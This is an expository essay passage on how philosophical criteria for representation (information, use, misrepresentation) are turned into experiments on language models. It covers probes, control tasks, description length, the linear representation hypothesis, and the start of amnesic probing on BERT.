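# Testing what language models represent: information, use and misrepresentation as experimental criteria

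## From theories of content to conditions that can be tested

A neural language model is a program that predicts words. It turns text into long lists of numbers, transforms them in a stack of layers, and produces a probability for each word that might come next or fill a gap. Engineers can read every number along the way and still not know why the model handles one sentence well and another badly. Researchers trying to explain this often say that the model *represents* a noun as plural, for example, or a film review as favourable. Cognitive scientists have long explained human and animal behaviour in the same terms. Philosophers of mind have theories of what makes an inner state about one thing rather than another, and of how such a state can be wrong. In recent years, philosophers and computer scientists have begun to turn parts of these theories into experiments on language models.

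A claim about what a model represents can help to explain why it succeeds or fails. A model may choose a plural verb correctly, for example, because it represents the subject of the sentence as plural. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), by the Stanford philosopher Jacqueline Harding, gives two invented examples of failure. In the first, BERT, a model that Google released in 2018 and trained largely to fill gaps in text, is trained further to judge whether sentences are grammatical, and wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room." A researcher suggests that BERT represented "waltzes" as a verb. In the second, OpenAI's GPT-3 is given a sentence in which the doctor tells the patient "she was unwell", and names the patient as the sick one. When "he" replaces "she", it names the doctor. The suggested explanation is that GPT-3 represents the doctor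 as male. Harding argues that each explanation could be true or false, so whoever proposes it should say what would make it true, preferably in a way that an experiment can check.

### Two senses of the word

In machine learning, "representation" usually means any list of numbers that a model computes between input and output, whatever those numbers do there. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, accept this thin sense in engineering, where it lets researchers describe, compare and manipulate internal states, but they object to drawing conclusions about what models represent from it alone.

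Cognitive science uses "representation" in a stricter sense, for an internal state that is about something, where the fact that it is about that thing helps explain what the system does. Harding marks the difference with a counterfactual: the system would have failed at the task if it had not represented the property. The existence of an activation does not imply that counterfactual. In the stricter sense, parts of a system represent things, so a layer of BERT could represent a noun as plural without BERT believing anything about nouns.

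People have long disputed how much must be added to the thin sense of representation. The philosopher William Ramsey posed what he called the job description challenge, which requires a theory to show that calling a state a representation explains something that would otherwise go unexplained. Grush (2008), in *Representation Reconsidered*, a review that shares its title with Ramsey's book, gives the reasoning behind it. One can almost always describe a system in representational terms and never has to, so the fact that such a description is possible shows nothing. Among newer theories, Ramsey criticizes the receptor notion, on which a state represents whatever reliably triggers it. Neuroscientists talk this way about cells that respond to edges, and modellers about units in connectionist networks, the family to which today's language models belong. Ramsey (2007), in *The receptor notion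 and its problems*, argues that the receptor notion "is not a useful theoretical posit of cognitive science". He holds that we lose no explanation if we describe the same state as a link in a causal chain, and that if we insist on calling it a representation, we must also say that an immune response represents a disease. The thin sense requires even less than the receptor notion, since an activation can qualify without responding reliably to anything in particular. If Ramsey is right about receptors, the thin sense therefore explains even less.

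An obvious repair is to require that the state have a function. On Fred Dretske's account, a state represents something only if the system came to include that state because it responds to that thing. Ramsey objects with the example of a gun's firing pin, which Sprevak (2011) sets out in his *Review of Representation Reconsidered*. The pin reliably links the pull of the trigger to the shot, and gunsmiths put it there for that reason, yet nobody thinks that it represents the trigger. Sprevak accepts that Dretske's conditions are too weak, but he does not accept Ramsey's further conclusion that connectionist models contain no representations, because content can help explain success. Suppose a person draws correct inferences about the edges of objects in front of her. A description of the causal chain in her brain leaves it unclear why those inferences fit the world, whereas the hypothesis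 that certain cells in the chain represent those edges explains the fit.

Sprevak's reply is plausible, and it sets a stricter standard for experiments. Finding a unit that responds to plural nouns would not satisfy Ramsey, because attributing content to the unit also has to explain when the model succeeds and when it fails.

Nothing inside a language model may meet this standard. Harding leaves this possibility open, though she finds the contrary view compelling. If nothing does, one could still describe how a model moves points around in a high-dimensional space and which outputs it gives for which inputs, but no intermediate description in terms of properties such as singular and plural would be true. Even someone defending that conclusion needs to know what would count as a representation.

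### Vehicle, content and a sentence with a gap

Philosophers distinguish a representation's *vehicle*, the physical or computational state that does the representing, from its *content*, which is what it represents. On a paper map, the vehicle is a pattern of ink and the content is the area it shows. Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, notes that the term "vehicle" lets researchers discuss a candidate state before deciding what, if anything, it represents, and that they usually tell vehicles apart by their effects on later processing.

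Neural network researchers often use the word "feature" both for something inside a network and for something in its input. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* quotes one influential paper on image models in which early layers "contain features like edge or curve detectors", which places features inside the network. In another, a neuron fires for "a specific visual feature, such as the color red", which places them in the picture. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that this ambiguity hides two research questions: which contents a model represents, and which of its parts carry them.

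For language models Harding fixes the vocabulary as follows. A system S performs a task D, which is a finite set of inputs together with a measure of how good each output is. Cut the model at some layer and it falls into two parts. The upstream part takes an input s and computes an *activation vector* h(s), a list of numbers of fixed length. The downstream part takes h(s) and computes the output S(s). In symbols,

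h(s) = S_Enc(s) and S(s) = S_Dec(h(s)),

where the subscripts are short for "encoder" and "decoder". In a transformer, the type of network to which BERT and GPT-3 belong, h(s) could be the running sum that each layer reads and adds to at one position in the text. The layers below the cut are then the upstream part and the layers above it the downstream part. Run the system on every input in the task and the result is a set of vectors,

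h(D) = {h(s) | s ∈ D},

which Harding calls the *pattern of activations*. This pattern is the vehicle. The candidate content is a property Z, a feature of inputs with a fixed set of labels, and each input has a true label (or, more generally, a true probability distribution over the labels). To ask what the model represents at this layer is to ask, for a given Z, what has to hold for h(D) to represent it.

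In one of Harding's examples, BERT receives "The man with the children ____ at us", with a placeholder where the verb should be, and has to assign probabilities to the words that could fill the gap. A model that handles English agreement must prefer "waves" to "wave", because the subject is "man", four words back. A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun, "children", would choose "wave". Here s is the sentence, Z is the number of the subject, the labels are singular and plural, and the true label is singular. The task D is a collection of such sentences, and an output is better the more it favours the verb form that agrees with the subject. If BERT gets the sentence right, a representational explanation would be that some vector inside it has the content that the subject is singular, and that later layers choose the verb accordingly.

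### Theories of what a state is about

Why would that vector be about the number of the subject, and not about the word "man", or about nothing? Ward (2026), following Ramsey, distinguishes what makes a state function as a representation from what determines its content. Martínez reports that many theorists treat these two questions as fairly independent, while others think we have to answer them together. The theories below mostly address the second question, though several address both.

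*Informational* theories start from correlation. In Dretske's theory, one condition indicates another if it makes the other more probable. A vector indicates a singular subject if singular subjects are more likely when that vector occurs than they are overall. But correlations are common, and relying on them leads to the *disjunction problem*. If a state means whatever reliably causes it, the causes of apparent errors become part of its meaning, and it can never be wrong. This is one reason Dretske also required that a state have the function of indicating what it represents.

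*Teleosemantic* theories start from function, or what a thing is for. A heart makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump blood. Ruth Millikan, who gave the approach its first full statement in 1984, distinguishes the producer that makes a representation from the consumer that uses it, and holds that the consumer determines the content. For Karen Neander, content depends instead on what the producer has the function of responding to. Applied to BERT, Millikan's version points to the layers that read the vector and Neander's to the layers that compute it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, functions in this sense usually arise by natural selection "or by some other similar process", which could include training.

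According to *conceptual role* theories, which Ned Block and Gilbert Harman defended, a state's role among the system's other states determines its content. On this view, a vector is about a singular subject if it leads the model to predict singular verbs, singular pronouns and so on. Harding cites two recent proposals to treat this as the natural theory for language models. The theory works well for grammatical properties. To explain how a state can refer to things outside the text, such as actual men and children, it needs either a further condition that determines reference or roles that extend beyond the model into the world.

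*Structural* theories, associated with Robert Cummins and with Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie, explain representation by a match between two sets of relations. A map represents a region because the distances among its marks mirror the distances among the towns. In a language model, relations among activation vectors would mirror relations among the things they represent. Testing for this differs from testing whether one vector correlates with one property.

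Nicholas Shea's theory, varitel semantics, draws on several of these. In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2018) allows both correlations and structural correspondences as relations that a system can exploit. Such a relation gives a state its content only if exploiting it helps to explain how the system performs a *task function*, an outcome that the system produces robustly and that some process, such as natural selection or learning from feedback, has stabilised. Because learning counts, a trained network can have task functions without any evolutionary past, but it is less clear which ones it has. Harding observes that developers train current models in several stages with different objectives, and that people then use instructions and examples in the prompt to give them tasks for which nobody explicitly optimised them.

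### Harding's three criteria

Harding does not choose among these theories, though she uses Shea's to show why her conditions matter. She takes requirements that philosophers of cognitive science widely endorse and asks how one could check them on a neural network. A pattern of activations represents a property, she suggests, if three criteria hold:

- *Information*: "The pattern of activations h(D) bears information about Z."
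- *Use*: "The information the pattern of activations h(D) bears about Z", she writes, "is used by system S to perform task D."
- *Misrepresentation*: "It should be possible (at least in principle)", in her words, "for the activation vector h(s) to misrepresent Z", that is, to be wrong about Z for some input s in the task.

In the agreement example, Information holds if BERT's vectors for sentences with singular subjects differ systematically from its vectors for sentences with plural ones. Use holds if the later layers rely on that difference to predict the verb. Misrepresentation holds if the vector for some sentence, perhaps one with the distracting plural "children" in it, could lead the later layers to treat a singular subject as plural.

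Use helps to explain why a system succeeds, and Misrepresentation helps to explain why it sometimes fails. Information and Use concern the whole pattern h(D), while Misrepresentation concerns a single vector h(s), because an error happens on a particular occasion in a system whose states generally track the property.

Harding calls these conditions "important building blocks in a theory of representation". She does not offer them as necessary and sufficient, because each philosophical theory will fill them in differently. Her approach, which she calls "operationalisation first", is to work out what an experiment would have to show and let adherents of rival theories adapt the result. She says that researchers who simply want to use the criteria could treat them as roughly necessary and sufficient in many experimental settings.

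The neutrality has limits. Harding says she means to accommodate teleosemantics, in both its producer and consumer versions, and conceptual role semantics. She does not list structural theories, and she develops the Information criterion in terms of correlation. She also acknowledges that the criteria alone do not settle which property a pattern represents when several properties occur together in the data.

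The experimenter also stipulates the task. Harding does this to avoid the question of whether a language model's states have any meaning independently of human interpreters, which philosophers discuss as the symbol grounding problem. She argues that her criteria are needed whatever the answer. If models can represent the world, we still have to find out which features of it they represent, and if their states have no meaning of their own, we still have to explain why it is useful to describe them as representations. Because the experimenter stipulates the task, a representation on her account is always relative to one. BERT's vectors might represent number for the purpose of choosing verbs but not for some other purpose, and a vector is wrong only by the standard of the chosen task.

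### Three levels of claim

Neuroscientists must also choose how much to require of a representation. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, sorts existing concepts of representation into three levels. At Level 1, a representation is any state that carries information about something. At Level 2, the information must also be relevant to the system's goals, or be in a format the system could use, or both. Researchers often test for a usable format by checking whether a linear classifier, which only weights and adds the numbers in a vector, can recover the information. At Level 3, the system must use the state, so that altering it changes later processing or behaviour.

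Harding's Information criterion belongs to Level 1 and her Use criterion to Level 3. In practice, experiments on the Information criterion rely on a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict a property from activation vectors. Researchers who restrict the probe to simple forms are already making a Level 2 assumption about what the system can read.

Misrepresentation is not a separate level in the review, because what counts as an error depends on the level. Suppose a person wearing prism glasses that flip the image entering the eyes reaches left for an object on the right. Her visual system seems to misrepresent where the object is, but her internal states carry exactly as much information about it as before, so nothing counts as a mistake at Level 1. Level 2 allows for error by assuming a goal or a type of decoder. If the job of a brain area is to signal faces, it errs when it responds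 to an electrical socket as it would to a face. Level 3 tests tie error to particular failures by looking for the state that made the system act as if things were otherwise. Harding's third criterion is closest to the Level 3 account of error.

Baker and colleagues deny that higher levels are more correct. Someone who has memorised a foreign phrase by sound, without knowing its meaning, has stored something that matters for learning the language but has almost no effect yet. A researcher who insists on actual use will miss it. Harding asks for more because she wants to explain how a model performs a given task now. This difference in purpose is easy to overlook. When Baker and colleagues informally polled visitors to their poster at a 2024 neuroscience conference, some placed their own thinking about representation at a higher level than their published claims, and nobody did the reverse.

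Level 3 claims are easier to test in language models than in brains, because an experimenter can read and change any activation in a model. For the sentence about the man and the children, a Level 1 claim needs only a statistical dependence between BERT's vectors and the subject's grammatical number, whereas a Level 3 claim needs evidence that changing those vectors would change BERT's preference for "waves".

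## Information: what a probe can show

To measure that dependence, treat the subject's number as something to guess and ask how much the activation vector helps. Let Z stand for the label of a randomly chosen input and h for its activation vector. Before anyone looks at the vector, the uncertainty about the label is its *entropy*,

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z),

where the sum runs over the labels and the unit is the bit. If half the sentences have singular subjects and half have plural ones, H(Z) is 1 bit. The conditional entropy H(Z|h) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, for someone who has seen the vector. *Mutual information* is the difference:

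I(Z;h) = H(Z) − H(Z|h).

In the balanced case it ranges from 0 bits, when seeing the vectors does not help, to 1 bit, when they determine the number of every subject.

### A lower bound from a probe's loss

Nobody can compute H(Z|h) directly, because that would require the true probability of each label given every possible vector. Experimenters estimate it with a probe, a classifier that predicts the label from the vector. They run the model on labelled sentences, store the vectors, train the probe on some of them and test it on the rest. For each vector, the probe outputs a probability q(z|h) for each label z, and training minimizes its *cross-entropy loss*. On one input, the loss is −log₂ q(z|h) for the correct label. This is 0 bits if the probe gave that label a probability of 1, and 1 bit if it gave a probability of 1/2.

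Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, show how the average loss bounds the mutual information. Let p(z|h) be the true probability of label z given the vector. Multiplying and dividing by p inside the logarithm splits the expected loss in two:

E[−log₂ q(z|h)] = E[−log₂ p(z|h)] + E[log₂ (p(z|h) / q(z|h))].

The term E[−log₂ p(z|h)] is H(Z|h) by definition. What is left over is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the probe's. It measures how far the probe falls short of the best possible guesser, and it is never negative. The expected loss is therefore at least H(Z|h), which gives

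I(Z;h) ≥ H(Z) − loss.

Suppose the labels are balanced and the probe's loss on the test sentences is 0.2 bits. The activations then carry at least 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 bits of information about number. They could carry the full 1 bit, because the loss doesn't distinguish uncertainty that the activations leave open from the probe's own error. A loss of 1.1 bits would give a lower bound of −0.1, which is uninformative because mutual information is never negative.

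The same loss guarantees less information when the labels are unbalanced. With nine singular subjects for every plural one, the entropy H(Z) is only about 0.47 bits, so a loss of 0.2 bits guarantees about 0.27 bits of information. Harding bases her test for the Information criterion on this bound. On her test, a pattern of activations carries information about Z if and only if one can find a probe whose average loss on unseen inputs falls below some threshold. The amount of information that a threshold guarantees therefore depends on the entropy of the labels.

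### Why information alone is too cheap

A better probe is always preferable for estimating mutual information, even if it is more complex, because it gives a tighter lower bound. Pimentel and colleagues drew this conclusion, contrary to the common preference for simple probes. They trained deep networks to predict parts of speech from the vectors of a multilingual version of BERT in eleven languages. In English, the tags had an entropy of 3.61 bits and the best probe had a loss of 0.23 bits, so the vectors carried at least 3.38 bits of information about the tags.

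They also proved that, without limits on the probe, the answer is known in advance. BERT computes its vectors from the sentence alone, and no computation on a sentence can add information to it (the data-processing inequality), so the vectors carry no more information about any property than the sentence does. If no two sentences yield exactly the same vectors, one could in principle work back from the vectors to the sentence, so the vectors carry exactly as much information as the sentence. This assumption is mild if one ignores rounding, since each vector consists of hundreds of real numbers and two vectors are vanishingly unlikely to match exactly.

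The argument holds even if BERT has learned nothing. If we assign each sentence a random vector, the vectors will almost surely all differ, so they carry full information about the number of each sentence's subject and about everything else the sentence determines. With no limit on the probe, every layer of every model therefore meets the Information criterion for every such property, and a perfect probe would measure a fact about English rather than about the model.

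The same experiments showed that real probes are far from perfect. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector whatever its context. BERT's advantage in English was 0.16 bits, and in six of the eleven languages it had none. In Turkish, BERT's loss was 0.36 bits and fastText's was 0.23. BERT's vectors must carry at least as much information as the identity of the word, because one can in principle recover the word from them. The deficit must therefore come from probes that failed to extract that information because they had limited training data. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) points out that a difference between two losses is a good estimate of a difference in information only when the probes fit both cases about equally well. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should study how easily a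 probe can extract information, but they did not offer a measure of it.

### Limiting what the reader can do

One such measure appeared the same year. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from an intercepted message in code. In Shannon's sense the coded message carries as much information about the enemy's plans as the plain text does, because unlimited computation would turn one into the other. For any real reader it carries almost none. Their definition therefore names the reader. Fix a *predictive family* V, the set of prediction rules that the reader may use. Let H_V(Z) be the lowest expected loss that any rule in V can achieve without seeing h, and H_V(Z|h) the lowest that any can achieve after seeing it. The *usable information* is

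I_V(h→Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z|h).

If V contains every possible rule, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. If V is smaller, the data-processing inequality no longer holds, and computation can create usable information, as decryption does.

A toy case shows how a layer of a network could do this. Suppose a vector has two entries, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the subject is singular exactly when the signs match. The vector determines the label, so the mutual information is 1 bit. A linear probe can only weight the two entries and add them up, and no choice of weights does better than guessing, so the information usable by linear readers is 0. If the next layer multiplies the two entries and stores the product, a linear probe can read the label from it. The mutual information is still 1 bit, but the linearly usable information has risen from 0 to 1 bit. Because usable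 information can change between layers while mutual information stays the same, we can use it to ask at which layer the subject's number becomes available.

A probe with many parameters may succeed because it has learned the task from its own training data, using the vectors only to identify the words. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested for this on ELMo, a language model slightly older than BERT. The real task was to give each word in an English corpus one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the *control task*, they gave each distinct word a random tag and kept it wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might be tagged as a preposition throughout. Because the tags are random, a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined *selectivity* as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

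| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large non-linear probe scores 97.3% on real tags, a tenth of a point above the linear probe, but it learns arbitrary tags almost as well, so its score is weak evidence that ELMo's vectors encode parts of speech. Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. Linear probes scored slightly higher on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but their selectivity was lower on the first (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which would help a probe that memorizes each word's tag.

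Pimentel and colleagues objected that memorisation is a large part of knowing a language, so a measure that penalises it needs a justification. They also noted that a control task removes ambiguity. For example, "love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but in the control task it always has the same tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) replaces the separate classifier with prompts to the model itself. This method scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. Selectivity therefore ranked it as the worst probe in the comparison, the opposite of what the paper's other test had suggested. The paper questions the premise that success on random labels is due to the probe alone. That doubt seems right, because a vector that makes its word easy to identify already gives the probe much of what it needs to memorise the word's tag.

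Researchers still use control tasks, and now adapt them to the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning will recover the correct answer when inserted elsewhere. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe might score well just by detecting position. To test this, one control shuffles the labels among states at the same position. The real probes scored higher than this control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This rules out position as the explanation, but not other shortcuts. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) goes too far when it takes high selectivity to mean that the activations "genuinely" encode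 the property.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, include the difficulty of learning in the score. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the activation vectors, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they shared a trained probe, she would only need enough bits to resolve its uncertainty about the labels, which over the whole dataset equals the probe's total loss, −Σ log₂ q(z|h). But Bob starts without a probe, so the message has to convey that too. The *description length* is the total number of bits.

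Alice can send the probe's weights, or she can use Voita and Titov's online code. She sends a small first block of labels uncompressed. She and Bob each train the same probe on that block, and she uses its predictions to compress the next block. They then retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until she has sent all the labels. If the labels follow a simple pattern in the vectors, the probe learns it from a few examples, and most of the labels take very few bits to send.

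On ELMo's first layer, a probe with two hidden layers reached 97.5% accuracy on real tags and 91.9% on random ones. Sending the real tags, with the probe's weights included, took 85 kilobits, while the random tags took 470. On the layer below, where vectors do not depend on context, accuracy was higher for the random tags (96.3% against 93.7%), but the code for the real tags was still shorter (163 kilobits against 267). Description length also stayed stable across ten probe settings, while accuracy did not. Description length is clearly better than accuracy for measuring how regular the relation between vectors and labels is, but it measures how hard that relation is to learn from scratch. BERT's later layers were trained on far more text than any probe sees, so a pattern that is hard for a probe to learn may be easy for them to use.

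### Probes as proxies

Each of these methods limits the reader, and that limit must be justified. Cryptographers limit the reader to what an adversary could feasibly compute. For a claim about what a model represents, the relevant reader is the model itself, so Harding bases the limit on how the downstream system, the layers above the cut, decodes the property.

We know exactly what arithmetic those layers perform, but this does not tell us how they handle grammatical number. If the downstream system consisted of a probe followed by a further computation on the probe's output, one could simply inspect the output. Real layers process many properties at once in the same sums, and no single probe is hidden inside them. Harding therefore works with a set of probes, the plausible *proxies* for how the downstream system could decode the property. A proxy has to be successful, and it has to satisfy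 whatever constraints the downstream system imposes. She proposes two:

- The *Linearity Constraint*: a proxy applies a linear transformation to the activation vector and converts the result into probabilities.
- The *Size Constraint*: no strictly smaller probe from the same family does at least as well.

The Size Constraint excludes a probe with a thousand hidden units from the set if one with ten does as well. Harding regards both constraints as defeasible and treats what belongs in the set as an open question.

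Her framework justifies control tasks differently from Hewitt and Liang's. On her reading, researchers who reject unselective probes assume that the downstream system does not decode the property by memorising, so a memorising probe would be a poor proxy for it. This assumption about the model could be false. Yetman's *Representation in large language models* (2025), a philosophical defence of the view that these models have representations, cites evidence that attention in later layers is typically responsible for the text that models memorise. Reciting a training passage differs from storing one tag per word, but a blanket assumption that later layers never look things up would need support.

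Proxies also make it possible to measure the information in a single vector. Mutual information is a property of the whole pattern h(D), because it measures how labels vary with vectors. A single vector does not vary, so its mutual information with anything is zero. Harding instead fixes a successful probe g and defines the information that h(s) carries relative to g as the negative entropy of the probe's prediction, −H(g(h(s))). If the probe gives singular and plural equal probability, the value is −1 bit, the minimum. If it gives one label 97%, the value is about −0.19, and if it gives one label 100%, the value is 0. The value does not depend on whether the prediction is correct, so the vector for "The man with the children" carries as much information if the probe gives 97% to "plural" as if it gives 97% to "singular".

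Harding points out that researchers also use probes to find where in a model to look. Probes with little expressive power often succeed only in a run of middle layers, which suggests that the property is easiest to extract there and that those layers are good candidates for closer study. A linear probe can identify these layers even if the downstream system reads the property non-linearly. For example, Hewitt and Liang's comparison of ELMo's layers is about location, so it would not require ELMo's later computation to resemble their classifier.

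A probe that accurately locates information about a concept in a model's activations may be a poor proxy for what the model uses to generate text. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces which internal features of two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, cause a linear probe's score for a concept and which drive the generated text. The two sets of features overlap little. The probes had found something that correlated with the concept, but the models mostly used something else to write. The result shows that a high score does not by itself make a probe a good proxy, though two small models are a narrow basis for a general conclusion.

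### What a failed probe shows

Yetman separates two conditions that a successful probe might seem to establish together. His information condition requires mutual information greater than zero. His exploitability condition requires that the system be able to use that information, meaning that its behaviour can depend on the state in a way that fits the state's content. A map of Toronto that I can only use to soak up spilled milk carries information about the streets that I cannot exploit.

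Yetman compares the problem to a scavenger hunt. If I am stuck on a clue, someone else's ability to solve it does not show that I can, because that person may be cleverer. Similarly, a powerful probe may extract information that the model cannot. Yetman uses small linear probes because if a child can follow the clues, surely I can too. But if the child fails, I might still succeed. The success of such a probe is therefore good evidence that information is present, but its failure is poor evidence that the information is absent. Yetman recommends training many different probes, and treats the failure of all of them as strong but defeasible evidence of absence.

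The comparison is convincing about a probe's failure but less so about its success. A child and an adult can both examine any clue, but a probe and the model it tests don't have the same access to the vector. A linear probe can put any weight on any entry because the experimenter trains it to find the information. The later layers of a trained model have fixed weights and may ignore the direction that the probe found. A probe's success therefore shows only that a system of the model's kind could learn to use the information.

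Failed probes have misled people in practice. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from earlier work by Neel Nanda and others on a language model trained on records of moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to tell black stones from white in the model's activations reached only 62–75% accuracy. One could have concluded that the model does not encode the board, or encodes it non-linearly. But when the experimenters relabelled the stones "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, accuracy rose to 99% at the fourth layer. Whether a stone is black depends on both whether it is mine and whether I am playing black, just as the label in the toy case above depended on whether two signs matched. A linear probe for colour therefore has to fail, even though the activations encode the board.

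The experimenters chose the labels, and their first choice was wrong. Experimenters also choose the inputs, which can affect the results. Lee and colleagues report that GloVe, a set of word vectors from 2014, solves 75% of the analogies ("a is to b as c is to what?") on one test but fewer than 30% on a larger one. According to Harding, success on unseen inputs indicates that the system could exploit a correlation, because it shows that the pattern generalises. But if the test sentences come from the same source as the training sentences, they will not reveal that a probe is tracking some other property that happens to correlate with grammatical number.

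Linear probes can also fail because the model encodes the information non-linearly. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports 10 combinations of model and task, out of 72, in which adding a vector to the model's activations made it answer correctly but decoding the activations through the model's own output layer did not reveal the answer. A small non-linear probe recovered the answer in five of the ten. With only linear decoders, the answer would have seemed to be missing in all ten.

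### Is the code linear?

A lot therefore depends on the Linearity Constraint. If models do not encode properties linearly, a set of linear proxies will miss what the downstream system reads. Baker and colleagues note that neuroscientists face the same problem. Linear decoding may be too restrictive, since single neurons can perform non-linear computations, and it may also be too permissive, since real neurons connect to few others and cannot form arbitrary weighted sums.

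In machine learning this is called the *linear representation hypothesis*. Its strong form holds that every feature a network uses corresponds to a direction in activation space, and its weak form holds that some do. The strong form is false. Lee and colleagues collect the counterexamples, several of them from 2025. GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, and three other models encode numbers in two-digit addition as a spiral. Whether a model encodes a relation between words linearly can depend on how often the words occur together. In GPT-J and OLMo 7B, researchers found a linear code for countries and their capitals, which often occur together in text, but none for companies and their chief executives. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) also calls the strong claim "almost certainly false", but accepts that directions can approximate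 some human-interpretable features.

A linear probe can sometimes read a curved code. If a model represents the days of the week as seven points on a circle, a straight line can separate each point from the other six, so a linear classifier can identify the day. But the circle does not fit the idea that a single direction represents how much of some quantity is present. Conversely, a linear decoder may fail to recover a feature that has its own direction. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes linear representation, in which features combine linearly to make up the activations, from linear accessibility, in which a linear decoder can recover them, and proves that non-linear decoders can do measurably better than linear ones. The Linearity Constraint requires linear accessibility. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the hypothesis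 as a family of hypotheses that differ over which representations count as the same.

Linear probes work on networks with many non-linear steps, and *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) argues that the architecture requires this. Transformer layers pass information to one another partly through linear maps, and a linear map turns the final vector into scores for the next word. The paper proves that any feature which passes through such a map must lie in the same subspace in every context. But its definition of such a feature already requires that a linear map can recover it, so the theorem does not show that all the features a model uses are linearly readable.

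Their experiment is more informative. They trained a small transformer to do modular division and replaced its linear output step with a non-linear one. In one run the model reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20%. In other runs the model arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded. A model with a non-linear output step can therefore represent information in a form that linear probes cannot read, but does so only sometimes. The layers after the middle of a language model also contain non-linear steps.

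Non-linear probes do not consistently outperform linear ones on current models. *PoolBench* (2026) tested both kinds on many concepts in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. Both were near perfect on easy concepts and near chance on hard ones, which were often syntactic, so linearity did not explain the linear probes' failures. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trained probes on activations from before a model starts its answer, to predict whether the answer would be correct. Under ordinary conditions, the non-linear probes did little or no better than the linear ones. When OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B was set to reason at length, the non-linear probe scored 0.76 and the linear one 0.64, where 0.5 is chance. But when the probes instead predicted the model's success rate, long reasoning hurt the non-linear probes more than the linear ones.

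Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about linear representation is well defined only for a stated model, layer, property and dataset, and the same should hold for the Linearity Constraint. For a model like GPT-3, the constraint is well justified at the last layer, where the next step towards the output is essentially a linear map. Lee and colleagues stress that the published proofs that language models encode concepts linearly also apply only to that layer. They list plurality among the properties that researchers found to be linear in the final layer of Llama 2 7B, which is encouraging for the example of the man and the children. At a middle layer, the case for a linear proxy is that linear probes have usually done about as well as the alternatives, and an experimenter who relies on it should also train some non-linear probes.

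## Use, tested by removing information: amnesic probing

Harding tests the Use criterion with a counterfactual. If BERT's later layers rely on a vector's information about whether the subject is singular or plural, then reducing only that information should make the output worse. For example, in "The man with the children ____ at us", BERT's preference for "waves" over "wave" should weaken.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) had already built an experiment on this idea in *Amnesic Probing*. They erased a property from a model's activations, let the model finish its computation from the altered activations, and measured how its behaviour changed. They could not use older erasure methods that retrain the model, because they wanted to study the model as it was.

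### Projecting a property away

Their method of erasure, *iterative nullspace projection* (INLP), came from work on reducing bias in models. It starts with a linear probe for the property. If the property has two labels, the probe has one list of weights w, and its reading of an activation vector is the weighted sum w·h. The vectors on which this reading is zero make up the probe's null space. INLP replaces each activation vector with the nearest vector in the null space:

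h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w.

The experimenter then trains a new probe on the altered vectors. If it is more accurate than always guessing the most common label, the experimenter projects again, and repeats these steps until no linear probe can beat that baseline. Elazar and colleagues stopped when the latest probe's accuracy came within one percentage point of the baseline. A probe for a property with many labels has a list of weights for each label, so each round can remove as many directions as there are labels.

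Removing one property by projection can disturb another, as a two-dimensional example shows. Let h = (2, 1) and w = (0.6, 0.8). The probe's output is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Since w has length 1, the projection subtracts 2w and gives h′ = (0.8, −0.6), for which the output is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. Now suppose that a probe for a different property has the weights (1, 0), so its output is the first entry. The projection changes that output from 2 to 0.8. This happens whenever the two probes' directions are not perpendicular. BERT's vectors have 768 entries, which leaves more room for perpendicular directions, but INLP can remove most of those dimensions.

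### Six properties in BERT

Elazar and colleagues erased six properties, one at a time, from the final layer of BERT: coarse part of speech (12 tags), fine part of speech (45 tags), the word's grammatical relation to the word it depends on (41 labels, such as subject), the type of any named entity, whether a phrase starts at the word, and whether a phrase ends there. BERT's output step then predicted each word from its altered vector. In the main experiment the word was visible in the input, so BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly before any property was erased.

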